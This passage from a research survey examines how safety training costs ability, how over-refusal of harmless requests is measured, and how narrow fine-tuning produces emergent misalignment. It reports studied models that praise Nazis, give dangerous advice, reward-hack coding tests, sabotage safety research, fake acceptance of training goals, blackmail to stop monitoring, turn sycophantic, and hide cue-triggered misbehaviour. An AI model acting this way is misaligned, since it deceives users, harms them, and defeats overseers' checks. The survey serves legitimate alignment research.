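Several remedies published since then change the training procedure. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, put the geometry of the previous section to work on real models. Each layer of a network multiplies its incoming activations by a matrix of weights, W. Niu and colleagues ran 1,000 samples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code through the model and collected the incoming activations as the columns of a matrix K. Suppose safety training changes W by an amount Δ. If ΔK = 0, then

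(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

so the layer's output on those samples stays the same. The changes that meet this condition make up the null space of K. At each step of reward training, the program removes the part of the update that lies outside this space. In practice almost every direction gets a little use, so the program treats a direction as free if the samples hardly use it. The protection is therefore approximate, and it only extends to other text that produces similar activations.

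On Llama3-8B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 34.2% to 16.8% on one benchmark and from 7.5% to 0.2% on another. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 75.4% to 76.4%. Among the seven ability tests, the largest drop was 2.9 points, on following instructions. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed almost no loss of ability.

Niu and colleagues also trained the same Llama model with eight other methods. Its GSM8K score afterwards ranged from 51.7% to 78.3%, depending on the method. Two of those runs nearly provide the control that Huang and colleagues lacked. Both used the same preference-training algorithm, but one used answers ranked by safety and the other used answers ranked by helpfulness. The safety version scored 62.6% on GSM8K and the helpfulness version 60.0%, both far below the model's score before this training. The safety version did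 worse on a test of general knowledge, scoring 57.8% against 60.5%. Much of the damage to this model therefore seems to come from the training itself, whatever its purpose.

The projection also did better than the usual drift penalty. Without any protection, reward training made the models safe but reduced their ability. With the penalty, they kept their ability but lost much of the safety gain. The projection largely avoided both losses, even though it moved the weights further than either alternative, so a large change to the weights isn't harmful in itself. But when Niu and colleagues built K from 2,000 samples instead of 500, the models kept more ability and became less safe, because the projection left fewer directions free.

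Sun and colleagues use a lighter version that, at each step, protects only the direction that improves reasoning and applies the projection only if the safety update conflicts with it. They train the model on mathematics and code at the same time. Their safety reward has four parts: the model must check the request for malicious intent in its chain of thought, the response must contain nothing harmful, the answer must agree with the reasoning, and a refusal should offer something useful.

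Average ability changed by +1.5, −0.7 and +0.5 points in models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights, respectively. The 7-billion model's average safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%. Sun and colleagues write that the method effectively eliminates the loss of ability from safety training, but the 7-billion model's score on one coding test fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, a drop that isn't visible in the averages. The extra practice in mathematics and code could also have hidden a loss. Their main tables compare the model with itself before any of this training. The right comparison is with a model trained only on reasoning, which their formula for a single training step uses.

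### Training on the model's own writing

Other researchers suspect that the training text makes models less useful. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, point out that the examples in most safety sets come from people or other models, so the model has to learn an unfamiliar way of writing along with the refusals. They first have the model rewrite each example's reasoning and answer in its own words. If a rewrite is too long or comments on the task instead of doing it, a filter restores the original text. They then train the model as usual.

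They tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' model. Its average score on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5% after ordinary training on DirectRefusal, and to 48.7% after training on the rewritten version of DirectRefusal. Its average safety score rose from 38.3% to 99.5% with the original text and to 96.3% with the rewritten text. The 32-billion-parameter model's average reasoning score fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original text and to 60.1% with the rewritten text.

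Rewording the refusals recovered about three quarters of the performance lost to safety training, with a small reduction in safety. This suggests that refusing is not the only cause of the loss. With two other training sets, rewording recovered only about 60% and 20%. It also replaces a single fixed thought with many different ones, so familiar style may not be the only reason it helps.

Xie and colleagues also varied how much of the training text was rewritten. With 600 examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% when none were rewritten to 66.4% when all were, and the model's answers to mathematics problems stayed closer to its original ones. In a related experiment, training on 600 examples that had not been rewritten gave an accuracy of 16.4%, compared with 29.0% here. The two runs seem to have had the same set-up, so chance may account for differences of ten points or more.

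The earlier formula for training error, −log p, suggests why familiar text would do less damage. Training on a token pushes its output score up with a strength of 1 − p. That strength is 0.1 for a token the model would probably have written anyway (p = 0.9) and 0.99 for an unlikely one (p = 0.01), even if the unlikely token only reflects an unusual turn of phrase unrelated to safety. Text from another writer contains many more unlikely tokens.

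In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) present OPSA, a method in which the model writes a new answer at every training step. They do this because even text the model wrote itself before training stays fixed while the model changes. A frozen copy of the model is given the same answer with an extra instruction in front, to refuse harmful requests or to help with harmless ones. At every token, training moves the model's probabilities towards those of the copy. To choose the instruction for harmful requests, they tried 30 candidates on the frozen copy and kept the one that most often turned an unsafe answer into a safe one.

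Where the model and its copy already agree, almost nothing needs correcting. Fu and colleagues found that on harmful requests the two differed most in the first ten tokens, at openings such as "Sure" and "Here", and much less after about thirty tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning weights every token in an answer equally. The table shows the change in average ability on five tests of mathematics, science and code, in percentage points relative to the starting model.

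| Starting model | Another model's answers (SafeChain) | Its own fixed answers (ThinkSafe) | Fresh answers at every step (OPSA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −12.7 | −7.4 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −5.1 | −3.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.2 | −0.7 | +2.5 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | −1.4 | −3.6 | −0.3 |
| R1-Distill-8B | −3.5 | −1.9 | −1.2 |

The average loss fell from 4.5 points to 3.5 and then to 0.4, although the model's own fixed answers did worse than another model's in two of the five cases. Fu and colleagues report their largest safety gains over ThinkSafe, an earlier method, on the smaller models, with 8.9 points for R1-Distill-1.5B and 5.5 for Qwen3-0.6B, though the smallest model still lost ability.

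Together these experiments suggest that much of the drop in performance comes from the training method. Some of the DirectRefusal model's drop may come from refusing problems it could still solve. Xie and colleagues kept finding stock phrases from its training in its responses to harmless requests. They think the same repetition explains why its answers to mathematics problems shared so little wording with the original model's.

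The speed of the change supports the same conclusion. Ten examples were enough to raise average safety from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the training set. Ten examples are too few to teach a model what is dangerous, so it must have been able to recognise most of these requests already. *EvalSafetyGap* cautions against the broader conclusion that post-training changes only a model's style, because the evidence covers particular models and settings.

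### Refusing harmless requests

Researchers measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, by asking models harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, a common benchmark, has 250 of these and 200 harmful questions.

Some requests are hard to classify as harmful or harmless. Huang and colleagues asked their models, "what is the f word in spanish?" The original reasoning model found the word after a long search, and the safety classifier labelled the answer as hate speech and offensive language. After SafeChain training, the model replied that Spanish has no such word beginning with f, which is false. After DirectRefusal training, it refused. Huang and colleagues treat the question as harmful, but a translator subtitling a film could easily ask it. The refusal might therefore count as a gain in safety on one benchmark and a loss of usefulness on another.

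Most of the remedies do worse on tests of over-refusal than on tests of ability. The method of Sun and colleagues raised false refusals from 4.7% to 47.7%, or to 22.3% when they added harmless requests to the training. OPSA included helpful examples from the start, but refusals on one set of harmless requests still rose from at most 0.5% to between 8% and 21% on all five models. None of the fourteen benchmarks in the main comparison by Niu and colleagues tests for over-refusal.

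The content of the training set matters more than its size. Xie and colleagues' original model answered all of the harmless XSTest requests. After training on 959 examples from R1-ACT, a set that includes harmless requests, it answered 81%. When it was trained instead on ten examples from the same set, all of them harmful, it answered 44%.

Over-refusal can occur without training. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a short reminder to Qwen3-8B's instructions that it must not answer questions that break the rules. Refusals on OR-Bench, a difficult set of harmless requests, rose from 15.1% to 40.9%. The weights hadn't changed, so the model can't have lost any ability. Training on a standard safety set raised refusals to 54.5%, and mixing in harmless examples only reduced that to 50.3%.

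Wang and colleagues' remedy keeps the safety rules in a separate document, which the model can look up or skip and answer directly. The model learns when to do each, initially from examples and then by reward. Training rewards safe answers to harmful requests and also rewards answering harmless but sensitive ones. It gives extra weight to whichever option the model uses less often, so that looking up the rules doesn't become automatic. OR-Bench refusals fell to 5.2%, while average safety rose from 68.9% to 99.0%. This agrees with the earlier calculation that harmful answers and false refusals can fall together if the reward distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

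The result probably looks somewhat better than it should, because the harmless training requests came from a larger OR-Bench collection and the classifier that judged the final answers had also assigned rewards during training. Refusals rose slightly on XSTest, from 3.2% to 5.6%, and on OKTest, a similar benchmark, from 5.3% to 7.0%.

### What ability tests miss

Most ability tests check only whether a model's answers are right, not whether it is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are correct. Pretraining encourages calibration because it minimizes the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. This average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies.

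Training by reward can undo it. Suppose that on some type of question answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, that the pretrained model gives them those probabilities, and that a right answer earns one point. On average A earns 0.7 points and B earns 0.3. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, the formula from the previous section gives

(probability of A) / (probability of B) = (0.7 / 0.3) × exp((0.7 − 0.3) / 0.1) ≈ 127

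After training, the model gives A a probability of about 99%, but A is still right only 70% of the time. A test that scores only the top answer shows no change, because A was already the top answer. OpenAI saw this kind of loss in GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, the calibration error on part of a general-knowledge test rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards.

The same calculation explains why answers become less varied. If people like story opening A slightly better than opening B, the model will nearly always use A. Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that training on human feedback made answers less varied than supervised fine-tuning did, although it helped models handle unfamiliar inputs. Supervised training on repetitive examples can also narrow a model's answers, as the stock refusals in Xie and colleagues' experiment show.

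In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, training clearly lowered the probability of correct outputs on the structured-data task, but the model's most likely output was still usually right. The 3.5-point drop therefore understates the damage for anyone who draws many samples from the model or relies on its probabilities.

None of this is specific to safety. A reward for correct mathematics or pleasant conversation would narrow the probabilities in the same way.

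### Can the tax be negative?

The argument for a negative tax is that post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant, which lets people use abilities the model already had. *The case for a negative alignment tax* notes that GPT-4 is far more useful than the version before alignment, and that the leading companies all adopted training on human feedback because they couldn't compete without it, including companies that, according to the essay, may care little about safety. Anthropic's 2022 finding supports the argument experimentally. The company explained the finding by saying that behaving well is one more skill, which large models can learn without losing others.

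This is convincing as a claim about alignment in the broad sense. But the comparison combines two changes, since training on human feedback makes a model both more helpful and less harmful. One commenter on the essay expects that a model trained only to be helpful would be more capable than one trained to be both. The essay's reply is that some techniques inherently improve both helpfulness and harmlessness, and that refusals account for little of the difference between GPT-4 and its unaligned version. This may well be true, but it doesn't show that making the model less harmful contributed to the gain.

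A cleaner test starts with a model that is already helpful and adds only safety training. The best candidate for a negative tax, where safety training improves ability, is OPSA on Qwen3-8B, which raised average ability by 2.5 points. All of that gain came from two coding tests, while scores on the three mathematics and science tests fell by 0.4 to 2.2 points. SafeChain training raised one of the coding scores from 82.9% to 92.7%, close to OPSA's 93.3%, but it made the same model more likely to give harmful answers, so safety can't be what improved the code. Sun and colleagues report gains in models that were also being trained on mathematics and code, and most of the gains that Niu and colleagues report are within the margin of error. These results support a tax close to zero with good methods, but not a negative one.

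Other commenters object to how the essay measures the alignment tax. They argue that a company still pays a tax if spending the same money on something else would have improved its models' abilities more. And even if alignment work makes today's models more useful, a safe version of a far more powerful system could still be harder to build than a dangerous one.

### When training for ability weakens safety

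Training a model for other purposes can also make it less safe. In Huang and colleagues' table, reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning on harmless data as a known way to remove a model's safety training by accident. But it also reports that trivial changes to the set-up could alter the measured safety by a surprising amount.

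In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion weights on five harmless datasets, including school mathematics and science questions. They tested the models with 1,840 harmful requests after each of five passes through the data. Safety generally got worse during the first two passes and then improved. By the end, both 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as at the start, the smallest model was less safe, and the fourth, which had started out quite unsafe, had improved. A developer's conclusion about safety would therefore have depended on whether they stopped after one pass or completed all five.

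Some of the apparent loss of safety came from measurement error. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, some models answered nearly everything with a single letter, including requests for dangerous information, and the safety classifier labelled many of these letters unsafe. The results also depended on the benchmark. After training on school mathematics, Llama-8B looked safer than before on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

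Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested SafeLoRA, a method meant to preserve safety during fine-tuning. It uses the difference between a model's weights before and after alignment as the direction of safety, and adjusts fine-tuning updates towards that direction if they differ from it too much. On science questions, the safest version of Llama-8B scored 67.7% instead of 74.1%, and its rate of harmful answers fell only from 3.6% to 3.3%. On school mathematics, SafeLoRA made a Qwen model both more accurate and safer.

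Fine-tuning can therefore weaken any behaviour that its training data doesn't cover, whether that is solving mathematics problems or refusing harmful requests. This would explain why mixing in pretraining text helped InstructGPT and why including harmless examples reduces over-refusal.

### From small open models to the largest

Nearly all of these experiments used open models with between 0.6 and 32 billion weights. Larger models might lose less ability, as Anthropic found in 2022 and as the geometry predicts for unrelated abilities. The three Qwen3 models in Fu and colleagues' experiment fit that pattern. After SafeChain training, the smallest lost 12.7 points and the largest gained 0.2. But of the two R1-Distill models, the larger one lost more after the same training.

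A bad training method can also weaken a large model. Huang and colleagues' main model was three times as large as Anthropic's threshold, yet DirectRefusal halved its reasoning score. Anthropic had used human feedback on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while DirectRefusal consisted of a thousand near-identical refusals. Companies probably use methods much closer to Anthropic's, so a commercial model is unlikely to lose as much as Huang and colleagues' model did.

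Sun and colleagues used 1,024 chips to give safety training to DeepSeek-R1, the only very large model in these experiments, with 671 billion weights. The share of safe answers on one benchmark rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and the share of responses with safe reasoning rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The main comparison for this model does not include mathematics or coding, where the smaller models' scores fell most.

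Strong models can also be hard to measure because they already score near the maximum. Qwen3-8B scored 97.0% on MATH500 before any safety training, which leaves little room for improvement and may hide a loss that only harder problems would reveal. Outsiders usually can't run the experiment on the largest commercial models, because companies rarely release the version from just before safety training.

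## Experiments in which narrow training changes unrelated behaviour

Tests of ability miss some harmful effects of changing a model, because the change can produce a new behaviour instead of removing a skill. In several experiments since 2025, researchers trained models on one narrow kind of text, and the models then behaved differently on unrelated questions.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

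In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security hole that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the trained model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the researchers reworded the questions to resemble coding tasks. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) adds that it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for programming.

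Betley and colleagues ran two controls, and neither made the model broadly misaligned. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The second control is more informative. The model learned to write exactly the same code, so the misalignment in the original experiment must have come from how the code related to the request.

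A simplified calculation shows how that could work. Suppose pretraining left the network able to write like many kinds of author, including a helpful one and a malicious one. Each training example then shifts the odds between the two:

odds of malicious after n examples = odds before × (P(example | malicious) / P(example | helpful))ⁿ

If the malicious author is just 0.1% more likely than the other to write insecure code when nobody requested it, 6,000 examples multiply the odds that the author is malicious by 1.001⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 400. If the user asked for insecure code, both authors would be equally likely to supply it, so the odds wouldn't change. A real network doesn't keep a list of authors, but the example shows why training on identical answers can have different effects depending on what the user requested.

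Any training set is consistent with many ways of behaving on other inputs. "Write insecure code" and "write as a malicious person would" both fit the 6,000 examples. The trained model follows one of these or a mixture, and the developer cannot tell which from the examples alone.

The effect also occurs outside code. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each. Training on either kind of wrong answer caused misalignment in every field, but training on correct answers didn't. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment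 than the obviously wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so losing safety training can't fully explain the effect. A reasoning model trained with rewards instead of examples also became misaligned when a grader gave inaccurate answers higher scores, even though its only feedback on each answer was a single number.

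The exact percentages are less reliable than the comparisons. Another model usually judges the answers, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the cut-off and the questions, and can reflect lost ability rather than changed behaviour. A single rate can also hide differences in the kind of misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

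### A persona in the activations

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what training had changed inside GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits a model's activations into many features, few of them active at once. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on wrong answers, then added each one to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misalignment.

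The researchers called one feature the "toxic persona" feature because, in ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Its activity also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was already more active, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

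The researchers' explanation is that pretraining teaches a network to imitate many characters, and training on bad answers strengthens a malicious one. Strengthening it lowers the training error by making those answers more likely, but also makes the character's other behaviour more likely. The phrase "bad boy persona" even appeared in the chains of thought of some of the reasoning models.

Training on bad advice also makes some of a model's features less active. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, Tom Dupré la Tour found the largest fall in a feature that is normally active at the start of an assistant's reply. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the affected models without making their answers incoherent. Removing such features from the original model did much less to make it misaligned, so they seem to protect against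 misalignment, while the toxic persona feature drives it.

Other researchers found a similar direction by subtracting a model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing this direction at every layer cut one model's misalignment rate from 17% to 0.25%. Removing it only from fine-tuning's changes to the weights cut the rate to 13%, so most of the training's effect must reach that direction indirectly. All the models in that comparison came from one starting model, which limits how far the result generalises. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) adds that similar directions don't show that the same components are involved.

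### Predicting where the behaviour appears

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect looks mysterious only because researchers have described it in terms of personas. Their alternative needs only the model as it was before fine-tuning. They recorded its activations on the training prompts and averaged them to get a centre, m. For any test prompt with activations a, they computed

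distance = 1 − cos(a, m)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two. Prompts closer to the centre should draw more harmful answers after training.

Li and colleagues tested this on 822 real chat prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, across 12 combinations of model and training set. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that closer prompts always drew more harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero. Distance did predict harmfulness, but the figure somewhat overstates how well it would do so for a single prompt, because they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that worked best for each model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also reports that activations recorded before training could predict alignment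 scores after it.

Li and colleagues changed the format of the training data but kept its content, rewriting bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average when advice became code, and rose when code became advice. This fits the distance account, because the ordinary test questions look more like requests for advice than programming tasks.

The results also cast doubt on the existence of a universal misalignment direction. In an Olmo model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04, no more alike than unrelated directions. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned.

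A model instructed to play an evil character gives harmful answers however far the prompt is from the training data, while a fine-tuned model gives them less often as that distance grows. Li and colleagues take this as evidence against the persona explanation. The result rules out a complete switch of character, but it is consistent with a persona that some prompts activate more strongly than others, which would also fit the jump from 20% to 65% in Betley and colleagues' experiment. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that examples in the prompt can produce the effect without changing the weights, which suggests that much of the unwanted behaviour is available before fine-tuning.

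### Warmer models make more mistakes

Companies train commercial assistants to be friendly, though none would deliberately train one to write insecure code. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations and had each answer rewritten in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten pairs.

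The final version of *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) reports that models trained to be warm gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average than the original models, whose error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on general trivia. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message also expressed sadness, and it was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions.

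Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. Four of the five models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the fifth, the smallest, lost 8.6 points on one test. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. They wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect to 7.0 points. Most importantly, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning as such wasn't the cause.

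The proposed explanation is that people who want to be kind often avoid contradicting each other in writing, so a model that learns to write more kindly may also learn to contradict less. Simply instructing two of the models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect, which supports this explanation. However, if some of the warm rewrites softened a correction, the models learned inaccuracy directly from the examples. The cold rewrites wouldn't reveal this, because making a response colder gives no reason to soften a correction.

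### A preference passed on through numbers

Unlike in the experiments so far, someone reading the training data could not have suspected a problem in what Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and re-examines the set-up. A "teacher" model is told to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards anything except numbers and separators. A "student", the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of these lists. When asked afterwards for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers enthusiastically about cats.

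Some algebra shows how numbers could carry a preference. Let g be the direction in the weights that most increases the preference for cats, and suppose the teacher is the starting model moved a small step εg in that direction. Let J be the table of slopes that gives the change in each output on number lists when each weight changes. The teacher's number outputs then differ from the student's by about εJg. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηεJᵀJg, where η is the step size. Its preference for cats changes by

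g · (ηεJᵀJg) = ηε|Jg|²

which is a square times two positive numbers, so it can't be negative. The student moves towards cats, if it moves at all, because the same weights produce both the numbers and the preference. The argument needs small steps and identical starting weights, and it leaves open whether the effect is large enough to notice. In the cat experiment the teacher also had an instruction instead of changed weights, so the algebra is only an analogy there.

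Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. Like many researchers, Cloud and colleagues had trained their open models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights W₀ and trains a small addition:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The matrices B and A are thin, and their shared dimension r, the rank, limits how complicated the change can be. The student picked up preferences best at intermediate ranks, peaking at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. With full fine-tuning, where every weight can change, the effect disappeared.

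The effect also depended on an apparently irrelevant opening instruction. One student model was trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a standard instruction that began "You are Qwen". The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when given the same instruction and 12.9% when given none, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. Switching on the trained addition only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles.

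Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. Their evidence is strong for open models. But it can't establish whether the conclusion holds for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, in which Cloud and colleagues reliably saw the effect, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. Developers use LoRA widely, so an effect that depends on it could still occur in practice.

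### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Training by reward can teach models something bad in a more natural way. A model can sometimes earn the reward for a coding task without solving it, for example by ending the program before the tests run. Researchers call this reward hacking.

In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks that allowed cheating. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious actors and pretended to accept their training goals. Safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misconduct from chat tests, but Dubiński and colleagues report that up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

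The most reliable remedy was to change the training instructions to describe cheating as acceptable. The models still learned to cheat, but the other misconduct fell by 75 to 90%. Anthropic has begun using this method, called inoculation prompting, to train Claude. MacDiarmid and colleagues think that pretraining links cheating with bad character and that the new wording breaks the link. As in the teaching control, permission makes the same act weak evidence of malice.

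Jose and Stastny reproduced both findings with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, and 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. As a control, they used the same tasks with the loopholes closed. They trained the model five times in each condition, then tested whether it would do things such as blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague. Models that learned to cheat scored worse, but with an instruction that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case", they scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

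Other experiments had different results. Golechha and colleagues, whose tests Jose and Stastny borrowed, found no measurable benefit from rewording the instructions in the models they tried. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking left two OpenAI models at 0% on the study's main misalignment test, although both became more likely to deceive users and remove safety checks.

Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the spread in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described cheating favourably and kept to this view when challenged in debate. Yet after it learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained without the documents. A developer relying on the model's stated opinions would have predicted less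 misalignment.

### Remedies that leave a trigger

Wang and colleagues removed nearly all emergent misalignment with about 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked almost as well. Dubiński and colleagues then tested whether such repairs hold when a question resembles the original training data.

| Training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers to questions with a cue |
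|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | near 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o: 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | up to 8.7% |

For the first two models, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as Python code. For the third, it was a note that the question was for a class. So even Betley and colleagues' teaching control had a hidden effect, though in GPT-4o it was barely detectable, at 0.3%. The last model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

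Inoculation prompting can leave triggers too. Dubiński and colleagues used training data that led GPT-4.1 to identify as Hitler in 31% of answers when a question asked for a particular format. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training instructions nearly eliminated this. But when the same sentence appeared in a prompt after training, the rate approached 100%. In some models, the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the behaviour back. Triggers were weaker when the model trained on its own outputs or on written reasoning, as in Anthropic's method. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test training by reward.

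A developer who doesn't know which training examples caused the problem is unlikely to guess the cue. This seriously limits testing, because all four models in the table would have passed a test that used only ordinary questions.

Training data can also make a repair look quicker than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately trained a 14-billion-weight model on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model then resisted a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They also found that a sudden turn in the weights, which earlier researchers had linked to the onset of misalignment, didn't consistently accompany it.

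### Artificial data and ordinary training

Developers are unlikely to train a product on 6,000 insecure programs or on uniformly bad medical advice, so Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mistakes that people had really made, including vulnerable code from public projects and wrong answers to mathematics problems. After they excluded models whose answers had become incoherent, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. In their artificial mixtures of good and bad answers, misalignment appeared only once bad answers reached about 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. Training on ordinary human errors therefore seems much less dangerous than training on deliberate, consistent errors written by a model.

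The controlled experiments show that narrow training can cause a broad change in behaviour, and the matched controls show which part of the data was responsible. We can't infer from them how often this happens in commercial training, where the bad examples are a small and unknown share of a very varied mixture. Reward hacking is a more realistic case than insecure code because models discover it during normal training, but Anthropic gave its models hints about the loopholes, as did Jose and Stastny.

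A harmless example from a real product suggests that the basic mechanism operates in ordinary training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins that grew over several versions of its models. The reward meant to encourage the playful style of ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality also tended to favour answers with creature metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

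OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without them. Some of the model's own outputs then became examples for later training, which probably reinforced the pattern. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4, so OpenAI added a written instruction to suppress them in its coding tool.

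## Experiments that adjust a network's internal signals

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights alone, whereas retraining changes the weights for every later request. Wang and colleagues used steering to switch emergent misalignment on and off in GPT-4o. If steering worked as well for everyday control, developers could suppress an unwanted behaviour without the loss of usefulness that training often causes.

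### Adding a direction

Suppose a developer wants to control sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe a recipe that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 under the name persona vectors. It uses five instructions to show a trait and five to avoid it, and puts the same 20 questions to the model under each, which gives 200 responses. A program records the activations at one layer during each response, averages them separately for the two kinds of instruction, and subtracts:

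v = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it)

Whatever the two sets share, such as the topics of the questions, mostly cancels out. To steer the model, the program adds a multiple of v to that layer's activations h as the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. Setting α back to zero restores the original model exactly, which retraining cannot guarantee.

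α can't grow without limit, because steering weakens the original signal. Transformers usually rescale activations to a standard length before the next calculation, so adding αv shrinks the contribution of h. If h has length 10 and v has length 1, at a right angle to h, then h keeps 10/√(100 + α²) of its strength after rescaling. That is 99.5% when α is 1, 71% when α is 10 and 20% when α is 50. When α is 50, the later layers receive little except v, an input unlike anything they received in training.

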